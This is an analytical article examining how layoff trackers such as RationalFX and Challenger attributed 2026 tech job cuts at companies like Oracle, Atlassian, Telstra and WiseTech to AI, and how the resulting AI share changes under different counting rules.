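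The cuts seem to have reduced WiseTech's workforce, with little hiring to offset them. WiseTech Global (2026) reported a headcount of around 5,500 in its annual report. Adding back the 1,200 gives about 6,700, and 2,000 is 30% of that, the same percentage RationalFX reported for the whole plan.

Of the six companies, WiseTech has the strongest claim to have replaced people with AI. But that claim applies to the roughly 1,200 jobs it had cut by June, and it would probably have cut some of those without AI.

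### Atlassian: money for AI, and for sales

Atlassian, also based in Sydney, makes software that teams use to plan and track their work. On 11 March its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs, or 10% of its workforce. In the memo, published by Atlassian (2026), he wrote that the purpose was to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to strengthen the company's finances. Enterprise sales, or selling to large organisations, is an ordinary business aim. He also wanted Atlassian to reach lasting profitability sooner and to reorganise so it could move faster.

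In a section of the memo on whether AI was replacing the roles, Cannon-Brookes wrote that Atlassian's approach was "not 'AI replaces people'", but that it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI affected which skills the company needed and, in some areas, how many jobs. Atlassian tried to keep people who could help it become an "AI-first company". By acknowledging an effect on the number of jobs, Cannon-Brookes conceded that AI had reduced the need for some of them, or soon would, but he did not say how many or in which areas.

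The spending shift is the main link to AI, but only some of the money was for AI. If, for example, half of the savings went to AI, a quarter to the sales force and a quarter to profits, only 800 of the 1,600 cuts could meaningfully be attributed to AI. The memo doesn't give the actual split, and RationalFX attributed all 1,600 to AI.

Some press coverage presented Atlassian's cuts as AI replacing workers. The University of Sydney article listed Atlassian among companies laying off thousands "due to increased reliance on AI". Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) gave two causes, the arrival of AI and a post-pandemic industry slowdown, but also described AI as able to handle many tasks previously done by people. In the April release printed by ITEdgeNews, RationalFX wrote that Atlassian had "explicitly framed" its cuts as part of a move to AI-assisted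 operations. That is partly fair, because Cannon-Brookes did write about changing how the company worked, but he put funding first.

Investors' fears about AI are a better argument for applying the AI label to Atlassian. According to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026), the shares had lost more than half their value since January, in a sell-off driven by fears that AI agents would make business software obsolete. Cannon-Brookes wrote that software companies faced a higher bar for growth and profitability. If the share price pushed Atlassian to cut costs, AI contributed to the layoffs even where Atlassian did not use it to replace anyone. Under Lee's rule at Layoffs.fyi, that would count as a response to AI-driven market disruption.

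The Next Web also noted that Cannon-Brookes had predicted Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, because demand for new technology was not fixed. He may still be right, since the company could cut engineers in 2026 and employ more of them by 2030. If that happened, it would be hard to argue that AI had permanently taken over the work.

Unlike WiseTech, Atlassian planned to finish its cuts quickly. The Next Web reported that the company expected to largely complete them by the end of June. Cloonan (2026) reported in *Atlassian to Cut About 10% of Workforce* that Atlassian put the cost of the restructuring at $225 million to $236 million and expected to record most of it by the end of March. RationalFX's first-quarter entry for Atlassian is therefore reasonable, even if some employees left a few months later.

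### Telstra: a label the company contradicted

Telstra is Australia's largest telecoms company. Its 650 layoffs come from two proposals in February 2026. HCAMag's *Telstra flags hundreds of job cuts in fresh restructure* reported that 442 roles could go at Telstra itself, mostly in the division that serves businesses and governments, and another 209 at a data and AI joint venture with the consultancy Accenture. Accenture owns 60% of the venture, so almost a third of the layoffs listed under Telstra were proposed at a company it does not control.

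Telstra told Information Age that it had not proposed to replace any of the roles with AI (*Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India*). It planned to move some work to the Indian IT company Infosys, and the joint venture planned to move some to Accenture's team in India. In iTnews' *Telstra to outsource up to 442 tech roles to Infosys*, a spokesperson linked many of the changes to the "ongoing reset of our enterprise business" and complained that complex old systems slowed the company down.

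The workers' union, the CWU, also blamed outsourcing. In *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026), it accused Telstra of replacing Australian expertise with "cheaper overseas labour". The union had an interest in criticising the company, but the two largely agreed about where the work was going, even though they disagreed about whether moving it was a good idea.

Telstra's job cuts are indirectly linked to AI. The company said its partners' AI capabilities would help it simplify its tools, and its chief executive, Vicki Brady, had told investors in 2025 that AI would probably contribute to a smaller workforce by 2030. Infosys and Accenture may also use AI to do the transferred work with fewer people. But a forecast for 2030 is poor evidence about jobs Telstra planned to cut by June 2026, and outsourcing to India was common long before generative AI.

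RationalFX did not list Telstra's cuts as AI-linked at first. Its early March edition counted 2,650 layoffs in Australia, all from WiseTech and Telstra, according to Newswav's *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026). The AI list in the same edition, printed by ITEdgeNews, includes WiseTech but not Telstra. As with Amazon, RationalFX can't have left Telstra off just to save space, because the list is almost complete.

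RationalFX had changed its position by the middle of the month. Dynamic Business' *From WiseTech to Atlassian* (2026), using data up to 13 March, reported RationalFX's statement that all four Australian companies had cited "AI implementation, automation and operational restructuring". By the summer, a tally with the same Australian entries, printed by the Oman Observer (2026), explicitly counted Telstra's 650 layoffs as AI-linked.

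Telstra does not seem to have said anything in between that would justify the change. When it proposed about 160 more cuts at its international arm, it again denied that AI would replace any roles, according to Information Age's *Telstra International cutting jobs amid AI push*. The same article reported that the Accenture venture had confirmed around 200 of its cuts and that affected staff could still apply for other jobs at the two companies, so some of the 650 may never have left.

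A likelier explanation is loose wording. In the March edition, RationalFX said its AI-linked total covered layoffs linked to "AI implementation and organisational restructuring". Telstra was restructuring, so RationalFX could have included it on that basis. But Amazon was restructuring too, and RationalFX apparently left out its 16,000 layoffs. By April, RationalFX had dropped restructuring from its description of the Australian layoffs and tied them to "AI integration and automation", a narrower description that fits Telstra even less well.

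### "Every single one" of Australia's layoffs

RationalFX claimed in April that "every single one" of Australia's 4,450 layoffs was tied to AI. That holds for Telstra's 650, about 15% of the total, only if "tied to" covers almost any company that uses AI or has a partner that does. WiseTech's 2,000 and Atlassian's 1,600 fit the claim better, for different reasons.

The remaining 200 were at Envato, a Melbourne company that sells digital images and templates. Capital Brief's *Envato slashes headcount by 30% amid AI ramp up* reported that the company planned to cut 30% of its 600 staff, or 180 people, after a "strategic review", while using more AI in its work. RationalFX probably rounded up. The article is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, since a company can adopt AI and reduce its staff at the same time for separate reasons. It also stated that Block had cut over 10,000 employees, which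 was roughly Block's entire workforce.

Information Age's *AI blamed for every Australian tech sacking this year* (2026) repeated RationalFX's claim about Australia while the figures behind it were still inconsistent. It quoted the RationalFX analyst Alan Cohen as saying that AI was "cited as the primary driver behind all of these layoffs" in Australia, and gave RationalFX's worldwide AI-linked total as 9,238. But Australia's 4,450, Block's 4,000 and Livspace's 1,000 already add up to 9,450. The worldwide total evidently came from the earlier edition, before RationalFX had added Atlassian and Envato or relabelled Telstra.

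Many of the "Australian" jobs were also outside Australia. *More Tech Layoffs* (Ekpotu, 2026) reports that only 30% of Atlassian's cuts were there, with 40% in North America and 16% in India. Envato's staff worked in Australia, New Zealand, the United States and Mexico. WiseTech had employees in 40 countries. Its restructuring costs of $23.7 million come to about $20,000 per job, against at least $140,000 at Atlassian. Atlassian's costs include giving up office space, but the difference is so large that many of WiseTech's cuts were probably in countries with lower pay.

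The 4,450 layoffs came from four companies with Australian headquarters, two of which accounted for 81% of the total. RationalFX presented the figure as evidence that Australia was unusually exposed to AI. But even if the labels were right, it would not be very surprising for so few employers to share the same one.

### Pinterest: resources for AI teams

Pinterest, a social media platform where people collect and share images, announced in January that it would lay off nearly 15% of its workforce as part of a plan to focus more resources on AI-related roles, Cloonan reported. According to RationalFX's summary of the company's filings in the March release, the cuts would also let Pinterest prioritise AI-focused teams and products, reduce its office space and streamline its sales organisation.

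This was mainly a skills shift, because Pinterest wanted more of its people working on AI. It was also a spending shift to the extent that Pinterest planned to spend the savings on AI products instead of staff. Neither explanation requires AI to have taken over the work of the people who left. For example, Pinterest might cut a salesperson's job to pay for a machine-learning engineer who does no sales work.

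Pinterest may also have shrunk by far fewer than 675 people. If it spent everything it saved on specialists who cost 50% more each, it could hire 450, and its workforce would fall by 225. But it may have hired far fewer specialists, or moved existing employees into the new roles.

Pinterest's figure of 675 is probably an estimate. It is exactly 15% of 4,500, so someone seems to have multiplied a rounded headcount by the percentage in the announcement. Since Pinterest was cutting "nearly" 15%, the true number may be a little lower. This matters much less than the uncertainty about Oracle's entry.

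RationalFX had good grounds for attributing Pinterest's layoffs to AI, since Pinterest itself gave AI as a reason. But it attributed every job cut to AI, even though the sales reorganisation and the smaller offices might have gone ahead without AI. The stated reasons do not show how many cuts each accounts for. Compare the Cloud later shortened the explanation to redirecting resources toward AI, leaving out the other reasons.

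### eBay and Livspace: reading a reason into the products

RationalFX noted in its March release that eBay had announced 800 layoffs and was investing in AI tools that could write product descriptions, sort listings into categories, suggest prices and automate some customer service. It concluded that these tools were "reducing the need for large support and operations teams", but did not quote any reason from eBay for the layoffs.

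Most of these tools do work that eBay's sellers used to do themselves, such as writing descriptions and choosing prices, which saves time for sellers rather than eBay employees. Automated customer service could replace eBay's own staff, but RationalFX gave no evidence that the 800 worked in customer service. The AI label may still be correct if eBay gave an AI-related reason elsewhere. In the release, however, RationalFX bases the label on its description of eBay's products, and by that standard almost any large technology company's layoffs would qualify.

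The case for attributing Livspace's layoffs to AI is somewhat better, because the company appears to have cited AI in explaining them, unlike eBay in RationalFX's account. Livspace runs a platform for designing and furnishing homes. Business Today reported that it had laid off around 1,000 people, nearly 12% of its workforce, as it tried to become an "AI-native" organisation. RationalFX wrote that executives had presented the cuts as part of a shift to a more technology-driven platform, with faster and more personalised design.

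It is hard to tell what "AI-native" meant for the people who lost their jobs. Livspace might already have had software that could produce room designs, and could have been replacing designers with it. It might have expected to build such software later, or wanted to replace some of its designers with programmers. The phrase fits all three possibilities, and it also sounds attractive to investors. Perhaps the most natural reading is that Livspace expected software to replace the designers later, since Business Today described the company as still attempting the transition.

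RationalFX assigned all 1,000 Livspace layoffs to Singapore, but Business Today described the company as based in Bengaluru. Moving the layoffs to India would raise India's total from 1,620 to 2,620 and lower Singapore's from 1,196 to 196.

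## Other evidence on AI and job cuts in 2026

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work, also sorts job cuts by cause. It publishes figures on announced US job cuts going back to 1989 and has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. Its *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) counts 217,362 job cuts in the first quarter, including 52,050 in tech, and attributes 27,645 of the total to AI. That is about 10,000 fewer than RationalFX's 37,638, although Challenger covers every industry and RationalFX covers only tech.

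Most of the gap comes from a few large companies that the two firms treated differently, so the lower number does not mean that Challenger is stricter about AI.

### How Challenger assigns a reason

Challenger counts cuts announced by employers based in the United States, in 30 industries, including government, hospitals and non-profits. Its researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive. The count includes early retirements and voluntary buyouts as well as layoffs. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns that some of the announced cuts are to jobs not yet filled and that others may never happen.

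Unlike RationalFX, Challenger publishes a table of cuts by reason. The entries in the March table add up to exactly 217,362, so each job appears under only one reason. But employers often give several reasons. Atlassian, for example, cited AI investment, enterprise sales, profitability and faster working in its memo. In such cases Challenger has to pick one reason or divide the jobs among them, and it gives no rule for either in its monthly reports.

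Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes how the firm classified two sets of job cuts. Visa said it was shrinking by 7% to become more efficient, and that AI would change how people worked. Challenger labelled those cuts "AI", though Visa seems to have been talking at least partly about the future. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, which the hospital called misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but Montefiore had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger chose "Technological Update (possibly AI)", the label it uses when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

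Challenger was therefore more cautious about 12 nurses than RationalFX was about eBay's 800 layoffs, for which RationalFX's evidence was a description of the company's products. But Challenger's AI category still covers more than jobs replaced by AI. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". Challenger can therefore count a company's job cuts under AI if the company says it made them to pay for data centres.

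### The first quarter

Later reports confirm the figure of 27,645 AI-linked job cuts for the first quarter. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) puts AI-linked cuts at 87,714 for the first five months, including 38,579 in May. Subtracting the May and first-quarter figures leaves 21,490 for April, which matches the 26% share of that month's cuts that the report links to AI.

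The March report appears to overstate total AI-linked cuts since 2023. It gives 107,094, but the totals in later reports imply 99,470. The difference of 7,624 is 7% of January's job cuts, the same share that Challenger attributed to AI that month, so Challenger probably counted January's AI-linked cuts twice. The mistake doesn't affect the first-quarter figure.

The two firms' counts compare as follows. The entries for Dell and Amazon under Challenger are inferences from its monthly totals.

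| | RationalFX | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Tech companies worldwide | All employers based in the United States |
| All cuts | 78,557 | 217,362 |
| Tech cuts | 78,557 | 52,050 |
| AI-linked cuts | 37,638 | 27,645 |
| AI share | 47.9% | 12.7% |
| Oracle | 25,254, all AI-linked | Few or none counted |
| Dell | Not among the ten largest entries | Over half of March's tech cuts, probably AI-linked |
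| Amazon's 16,000 | Apparently not AI-linked | Not AI-linked, or only in part |

Oracle's layoffs explain most of the difference between RationalFX's count and Challenger's. Challenger published its report on 2 April, two days after Oracle's emails went out, and wrote that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs but "has not released a total figure". Challenger counted only 18,720 tech cuts in all of March, so it can't have included an estimate for Oracle like RationalFX's. It may have added Oracle in April, when it recorded 19,712 cuts in Texas, Oracle's home state, but the published reports don't show whether it did.

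Without Oracle, RationalFX's AI-linked total drops to 12,384. Of those layoffs, 5,450 were at the four Australian companies and Livspace, which are mostly outside Challenger's scope, though it may count some of the American jobs they cut. That leaves at most 6,934 AI-linked layoffs at American companies other than Oracle, while Challenger found four times as many.

Many of Challenger's extra cuts probably came from the computer maker Dell. In its March report, Challenger says that Dell accounted for most of that month's tech cuts, which means more than 9,360 jobs. In the report's table of reasons, only AI (15,341 cuts) and closings (13,931) have totals that large. Dell was not closing, so unless Challenger split Dell's cuts between several reasons, it must have labelled them AI-linked. They would then make up over a third of its AI total for the quarter.

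Dell is not among RationalFX's ten largest entries, the smallest of which is 1,500 layoffs. RationalFX may have had good reason to leave Dell out. Challenger took the reduction from Dell's annual filing, and such filings compare year-end headcount with the previous year's. If Challenger used that comparison, it recorded a net change over twelve months as job cuts announced in March, and many of the people may have left in 2025. Oracle's annual report shows that a net change can differ greatly from the number of people laid off. RationalFX's and Challenger's AI totals therefore each rely heavily on a single company, and nobody outside that company knew how many people it laid off in the first quarter.

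Like RationalFX, Challenger seems not to have attributed Amazon's cuts to AI. It attributed 12,304 cuts to AI in January and February combined, so it can't have included all 16,000 jobs that Amazon cut on 28 January. If neither firm copied the other, their agreement gives RationalFX's decision some support, though both may simply have noticed that Amazon's message to staff did not mention AI.

Challenger's AI share of 13% is not comparable to RationalFX's 47.9%, because Challenger's total includes cuts at airlines, schools and hospitals. If every AI-linked cut in Challenger's count had been at a tech company, AI's share of tech cuts would be 53%. The real share must be lower if any other industry cited AI. Challenger's tables list cuts by industry and by reason, but not by both together, so the difference can't be calculated from them.

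### From March to November

AI was the leading reason for job cuts in Challenger's count every month from March to July. The lead was sometimes narrow and depended on how Challenger categorizes the other reasons. In March, it attributed 15,341 cuts to AI, 8,726 to restructuring and 6,514 to cost-cutting. Together, restructuring and cost-cutting accounted for 15,240 cuts, 101 fewer than AI.

The monthly figures since January are very uneven. Those for January and February are approximate, and those for August and September come from subtracting other months from the year's total.

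| 2026 | All cuts | AI-linked cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
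| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Monthly AI-linked job cuts fell by 97% between May and October, then recovered in November. These swings reflect when a handful of large employers made announcements and how they worded them, not changes in what AI can do. Block's 4,000 layoffs, announced on 26 February, would account for most of that month's AI-linked cuts.

The same pattern appeared outside tech in November. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) names two employers that cited AI among their reasons for job cuts, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 16,807 cuts in consumer products and 5,711 in insurance. Together these slightly exceed the month's AI total, so the two companies could account for nearly all of it.

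Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger says it records the announced figure even when an employer gives a range or spreads the cuts over several years. November's figure of 20,992 therefore probably includes thousands of people who will still have their jobs in 2028, doing work that Procter & Gamble expects to automate later. RationalFX's tally had the same problem with WiseTech's 2,000 job cuts, but over a much shorter period.

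The growth since 2025 in cuts attributed to AI also partly reflects a change in how they are described. In the first half of 2025, HR Dive reported, Challenger attributed 20,000 cuts to technology such as automation and only 75 to AI. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some employers were calling AI a "technological update". By the end of the year, the number attributed to AI had reached 54,836, almost all from the second half, while the technological category had barely grown, to 20,219. In the first seven months of 2026, Challenger attributed only 1,365 cuts to technological updates.

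Human Resources Director reported that AI-linked cuts through November were up 160% on the year before. If cuts attributed to "technological updates" are added to the AI total in both years, the increase is about 90%, assuming that category stayed nearly empty after July. That is still a large rise, but some of the employers behind it may have made the same kind of cuts in 2026 that others made in 2025 under a different label.

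Andy Challenger explained the change of wording in the July report. He said naming AI "can win over investors" but drive away current and future employees, and that companies had moved from hedging about it to "aggressively citing it". Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from the research firm Oxford Economics, which wrote that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past overhiring. Fortune also quoted Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, on research into "phantom layoffs". Companies announce these layoffs to please the stock market and never carry them out, but a count of announcements would include them.

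### Asking employers directly

Challenger and RationalFX both depend on what employers choose to say in public, but governments can require employers to answer. New York already asks employers about automation on its WARN form. Tech Jack Solutions' *What the Challenger Data Actually Establishes About AI Displacement* reports that Connecticut, Illinois and California have advanced legislation on AI and the workforce, including proposals for employers to disclose decisions involving AI.

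The answers will depend heavily on what the question asks. An employer that cuts jobs to pay for data centres can truthfully say that automation played no part, so Oracle could probably have answered no for most of its layoffs. Block would have found it much harder to answer no after Dorsey's letter. An employer that expects to automate the work next year might reasonably answer either way. A company can therefore truthfully tell investors that its layoffs are about AI and tell the state that they are not about automation.

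Employers also have reason to deny replacing workers with AI when admitting it has consequences. The nurses' new contract would require Montefiore to meet union leaders if it replaced staff with AI, and the nurses had filed a grievance. The hospital may have been right that the union's account was misleading, but it had something to lose by agreeing with it. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulations develop, which would make the effect of AI on jobs "more opaque". Companies could then admit to replacing workers with AI less often on a mandatory form than they do now in press releases.

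Forms attached to mass-layoff notices can also miss small job cuts. Montefiore's 12 jobs are far below the federal threshold for a WARN notice, and an employer that replaces people a few at a time may never have to file one.

### Evidence that does not depend on stated reasons

Blumenfeld put announced job cuts through November 2026 at 692,510, 41% below the same months of 2025. Much of that drop is due to the federal government, which cut an exceptional number of jobs in 2025, but cuts outside government still fell by more than a fifth. If AI were adding a large number of layoffs to the usual ones, total cuts should have risen, unless something else was pushing them down.

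AI-linked cuts rose by about 88,000 over the same period, while cuts for all other reasons outside government fell by well over 250,000. One possible explanation is that business conditions improved for most employers while AI displaced some workers. Another is that employers may now be citing AI for cuts they would once have attributed to restructuring. Both are probably true to some degree, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

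Any effect of AI on job cuts should be easiest to see in tech. Through July, tech companies had announced 67% more cuts than in the same months of 2025. From August to November they announced 29,427, less than half of the 64,285 a year earlier. By the end of November, the total for the year was 16% above the same period of 2025. If AI were steadily replacing tech workers, cuts would not normally drop like this, although companies may have made their cuts early in the year and then waited to see how they managed.

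In the first quarter, tech companies announced plans to hire only 250 people, against 52,050 cuts. By the end of July, their announced hiring plans had reached 17,231, three times as many as a year earlier, according to the July report. Companies announced most of these plans in May, which was also the sector's worst month for cuts. A skills shift would produce this pattern, but this is weak evidence of one because the reports do not describe the new jobs, and most companies hire without announcing it.

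Economists who work with broader labour data have mostly been sceptical of mass replacement. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini of the labour market analytics firm Lightcast rejected the idea that AI was taking over jobs "en masse", saying "we are not seeing that in the labor data". She gave no figures, and AI could cause many job cuts without replacing workers "en masse". Even if AI had caused all 142,393 cuts that Challenger linked to it, they would amount to less than 0.1% of the American labour force of about 170 million, and national employment figures would hardly change. The absence of mass replacement in such data is good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but it is very little evidence of whether RationalFX was right about 37,638 jobs.

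An effect of that size would show up only in narrower groups, such as new graduates or the staff of particular companies. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, says several studies found that AI has not yet caused large-scale unemployment, but that layoffs have been relatively high at large companies that adopted AI and that workers early in their careers have been hit harder. Layoff trackers also cover large companies best. AI may not have caused the layoffs at the companies that adopted it, since a company under pressure to cut costs has reason both to buy AI tools and to dismiss staff.

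Finance and insurance are a useful comparison with tech because they are also adopting AI quickly. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, Ryan Nunn, director of research at the Yale Budget Lab, said hiring in the two sectors had softened a little as adoption rose, but had also softened in the wider labour market. Challenger's figures are evidence against a wave of layoffs at financial firms, where announced cuts were down 31% through July. Insurance cuts more than doubled over the year to November, but from a low base, and much of the increase came in a single month.

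As Nunn's point about hiring shows, layoff counts also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. If software takes over clerks' work and a bank stops replacing those who leave, AI has eliminated those jobs. Neither RationalFX nor Challenger would count them, however carefully they labeled layoffs. The counts may therefore understate AI's effect on jobs even while they overstate its part in the layoffs they record.

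CFO Brew also cites a study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research in which finance chiefs expected their workforces to shift from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones. These are executives' forecasts, which can go out of date quickly, as Cognizant's year showed. Still, finance chiefs answering researchers have less reason to impress investors than chief executives announcing layoffs. Zhao, another of CFO Brew's interviewees, thought that many current layoffs were about "resource reallocation", which amounts to a shift in spending.

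## How the AI share changes with the rule

RationalFX's 47.9% AI share is based on job-cut numbers and reasons for the layoffs that vary in quality. Some employers gave both, while for others RationalFX, the press or a bank supplied what was missing.

| Company | Layoffs in the tally | Who supplied the number | Who linked the cuts to AI | Link to AI that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
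| Oracle | 25,254 | Probably a bank, apart from 254 | Oracle for an unstated part, RationalFX for all | Mostly spending shift |
| Amazon | 16,000 | Amazon | Some of the press; Amazon denied it for most | Possibly spending shift |
| Block | 4,000 | Block | Block | Current and expected replacement |
| WiseTech | 2,000 | WiseTech | WiseTech | Current and expected replacement |
| Atlassian | 1,600 | Atlassian | Atlassian | Spending shift and skills shift |
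| Livspace | 1,000 | Press reports | Livspace, apparently | Perhaps expected replacement |
| eBay | 800 | eBay | RationalFX | None established |
| Pinterest | 675 | Someone's estimate from "nearly 15%" | Pinterest | Skills shift and spending shift |
| Telstra | 650 | Telstra and its joint venture | RationalFX; Telstra denied replacing roles | None directly |

Only Block, WiseTech and Atlassian clearly gave both a layoff figure and a reason involving AI. Their 7,600 layoffs are 9.7% of the tally. Oracle, which accounts for two-thirds of the AI-linked total, is not one of these three companies.

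If "AI-linked" covered only layoffs where the employer said AI was taking over the work, the main entries left would be Block and WiseTech, with 6,000 layoffs between them, or 7.6% of the tally. That figure overstates AI's role at both companies, which had other reasons to cut jobs, but it also leaves out Oracle, which said coding tools had let it shrink its development teams. Adding 7,000 for Oracle, the whole net fall in its research and development staff over the year, would raise the share to 16.5%.

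TradingPlatforms tried a similar split in a late-April release that African Eye Report printed. The release described Oracle, Meta, Snap and eBay as moving money from payroll into AI, and named Atlassian, Block and Telstra as cases where AI tools were changing the workforce more directly. The second group had 6,250 layoffs, or 6.7% of TradingPlatforms's tally at the time. That share is close to 7.6%, but partly by luck, because Telstra had denied replacing anyone with AI and Atlassian had mostly talked about money.

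Under a very loose rule that counted every layoff at a company investing heavily in AI, the AI share would be about 70%. That rule would count Amazon's 16,000 layoffs and all 2,200 of Meta's, as well as Oracle's.

Scott (2026), in *AI Surge Drives Tech Sector Layoff Rate To 20-Year High*, defends the looser approach by arguing that automation and the shift of money to AI infrastructure produce "the same labor-market outcome", because either way companies need fewer workers for the same revenue. The difference may not matter much to someone who has just lost a job. But a company that dismisses salespeople to buy chips may hire again once it has built its data centres, while a company whose software does the selling does not need to.

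### Recalculating with Oracle and Amazon

The table below changes one or two entries at a time and leaves the rest of RationalFX's figures unchanged. Oracle's layoffs are in both the AI-linked total and the overall total, so changing their number changes both totals.

| Change to the tally | AI-linked layoffs | All layoffs | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,638 | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| Remove Oracle | 37,638 − 25,254 = 12,384 | 78,557 − 25,254 = 53,303 | 23.2% |
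| Count Oracle, but not as AI-linked | 12,384 | 78,557 | 15.8% |
| Label Amazon's cuts AI, as in 2025 | 37,638 + 16,000 = 53,638 | 78,557 | 68.3% |
| Set Oracle's March round at 10,000 | 37,638 − 15,000 = 22,638 | 78,557 − 15,000 = 63,557 | 35.6% |
| Set it at 20,000 | 37,638 − 5,000 = 32,638 | 78,557 − 5,000 = 73,557 | 44.4% |
| Set it at 30,000 | 37,638 + 5,000 = 42,638 | 78,557 + 5,000 = 83,557 | 51.0% |
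| Remove Oracle and Amazon | 12,384 | 53,303 − 16,000 = 37,303 | 33.2% |

The AI share depends more on whether Oracle's layoffs are attributed to AI than on their exact number. No longer attributing them to AI lowers the share by 32 percentage points, whereas reducing the count for the March round from 25,000 to 10,000 lowers it by 12. Scott put Oracle's job losses at 21,000, but that figure is the net fall in its workforce over a year. Using it for the whole Oracle entry would give an AI share of 44.9%, close to the published share.

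Without Oracle, the AI share is 23.2%, but that figure depends heavily on Amazon, whose 16,000 unlabelled layoffs make up 30% of those that remain. Removing Amazon as well raises the share to 33.2%, and then removing Block lowers it to 25.2%. There is no obvious place to stop removing large companies, so none of these figures is clearly the typical share.

Oracle's label also doesn't have to be all or nothing. If Oracle laid off N people and AI accounted for a fraction f of those layoffs, the share is:

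AI share = (12,384 + f × N) / (53,303 + N)

Oracle's restructuring costs in earlier years suggest that up to a quarter of its 2026 cuts might have happened without AI's influence. With f at three-quarters and N at 25,254, the AI share is 39.9%. If, in addition, the March round was only 10,000, N is 10,254 and the share falls to 31.6%. Both shares are still large, but only under a rule that includes cuts made to pay for data centres.

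### From 4.7% in February to 47.9% in April

RationalFX's AI share rose from 4.7% in the February edition (at least 1,430 of 30,700 layoffs), printed by ITEdgeNews (2026), to 20.4% by 9 March (9,238 of 45,363).

That first increase was 7,808 layoffs. Block, WiseTech, Livspace and eBay account for 7,800 of them.

RationalFX also changed how it classified job cuts at Block. In February, it listed about 1,100 and tied them to performance reviews and strategic realignment, according to the text in African Eye Report. It can't have labelled them AI, because its AI total then included only 755 cuts besides Pinterest's 675. In March, it replaced the 1,100 with 4,000 and labelled all of them AI, presumably including people it had earlier expected to go for other reasons. Leaving 1,100 of the 4,000 unlabelled would lower the April share to 46.5%.

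Oracle accounted for 25,000 of the 28,400 AI-linked layoffs added between March and April. Without them, the AI share in April would have been 23.6% (12,638 of 53,557), only about three points above March. Most of the other 3,400 came from Atlassian, Envato and the relabelling of Telstra layoffs as AI-linked.

### The comparison with 2025

The AI share changed little between RationalFX's 2025 editions. RationalFX linked 27.3% of layoffs to AI by October (50,184 of about 184,000) and 28.5% for the full year (69,840 of 244,851). The 47.9% share for the first quarter of 2026 is about two-thirds higher than the full-year figure, but it suggests that AI's part in tech layoffs grew only if RationalFX applied the same rule in both years.

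RationalFX's descriptions of the rule varied even within one release. In the full-year edition, which African Eye Report printed, it first attributed the 69,840 cuts to "company restructuring and the expanding use of AI" and later called them "directly linked to AI and automation". The first description could include cuts that had nothing to do with AI, since many companies restructure for other reasons.

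Microsoft's layoffs are the clearest sign that the rule changed. IEEE ComSoc listed 19,215 layoffs at Microsoft by October 2025, made as the company "prioritizes AI investments". RationalFX gave a similar explanation for Oracle's layoffs in 2026. Yet Microsoft is not among the top ten companies for AI layoffs in 2025, even though the tenth had only 1,350. If RationalFX had treated Microsoft in 2025 as it treated Oracle in 2026, the AI share for 2025 would have been about 36%.

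Two other entries on the 2025 list look doubtful. One is the 2,000 layoffs at Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app. It had only about 830 full-time employees at the end of 2024, so the 2,000 can't all have been employees. RationalFX may have counted contractors. In April 2025 Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, but he gave no number.

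The other is IBM, with 9,000. IEEE ComSoc put IBM's layoffs at roughly 17,000 to 19,700 and described a restructuring that moved some roles to India and aligned the workforce with areas like AI and cloud computing. Both numbers could be right if RationalFX attributed only some of the cuts to AI. But RationalFX's list does not separate jobs that moved to India, which people still do, from any that AI had taken over.

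RationalFX also seems to have added IBM's 9,000 layoffs fairly late. Cohen (2025), writing for RationalFX in June, named Intel, Panasonic and Microsoft as the companies with the most layoffs so far that year. Microsoft was third with 8,840, so an entry of 9,000 for IBM would have taken its place in the top three.

Removing Duolingo from the 2025 tally and taking the AI label off IBM leaves 58,840 AI-linked layoffs out of 242,851, or 24.2%. Also taking the label off Amazon's 14,000 October cuts, to match RationalFX's apparent treatment of the January round, would lower the share to 18.5%. These corrections increase the apparent rise into 2026, while the Microsoft correction reduces it. The published figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the rise was real.

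### Editions after April

TradingPlatforms kept its nearly identical series going after April, though it is unclear whether it is connected to RationalFX.

| Edition | Publisher | AI-linked layoffs | All layoffs | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | RationalFX | 50,184 | about 184,000 | 27.3% |
| All of 2025 | RationalFX | 69,840 | 244,851 | 28.5% |
| February 2026 | RationalFX | at least 1,430 | 30,700 | 4.7% |
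| March 2026 | RationalFX | 9,238 | 45,363 | 20.4% |
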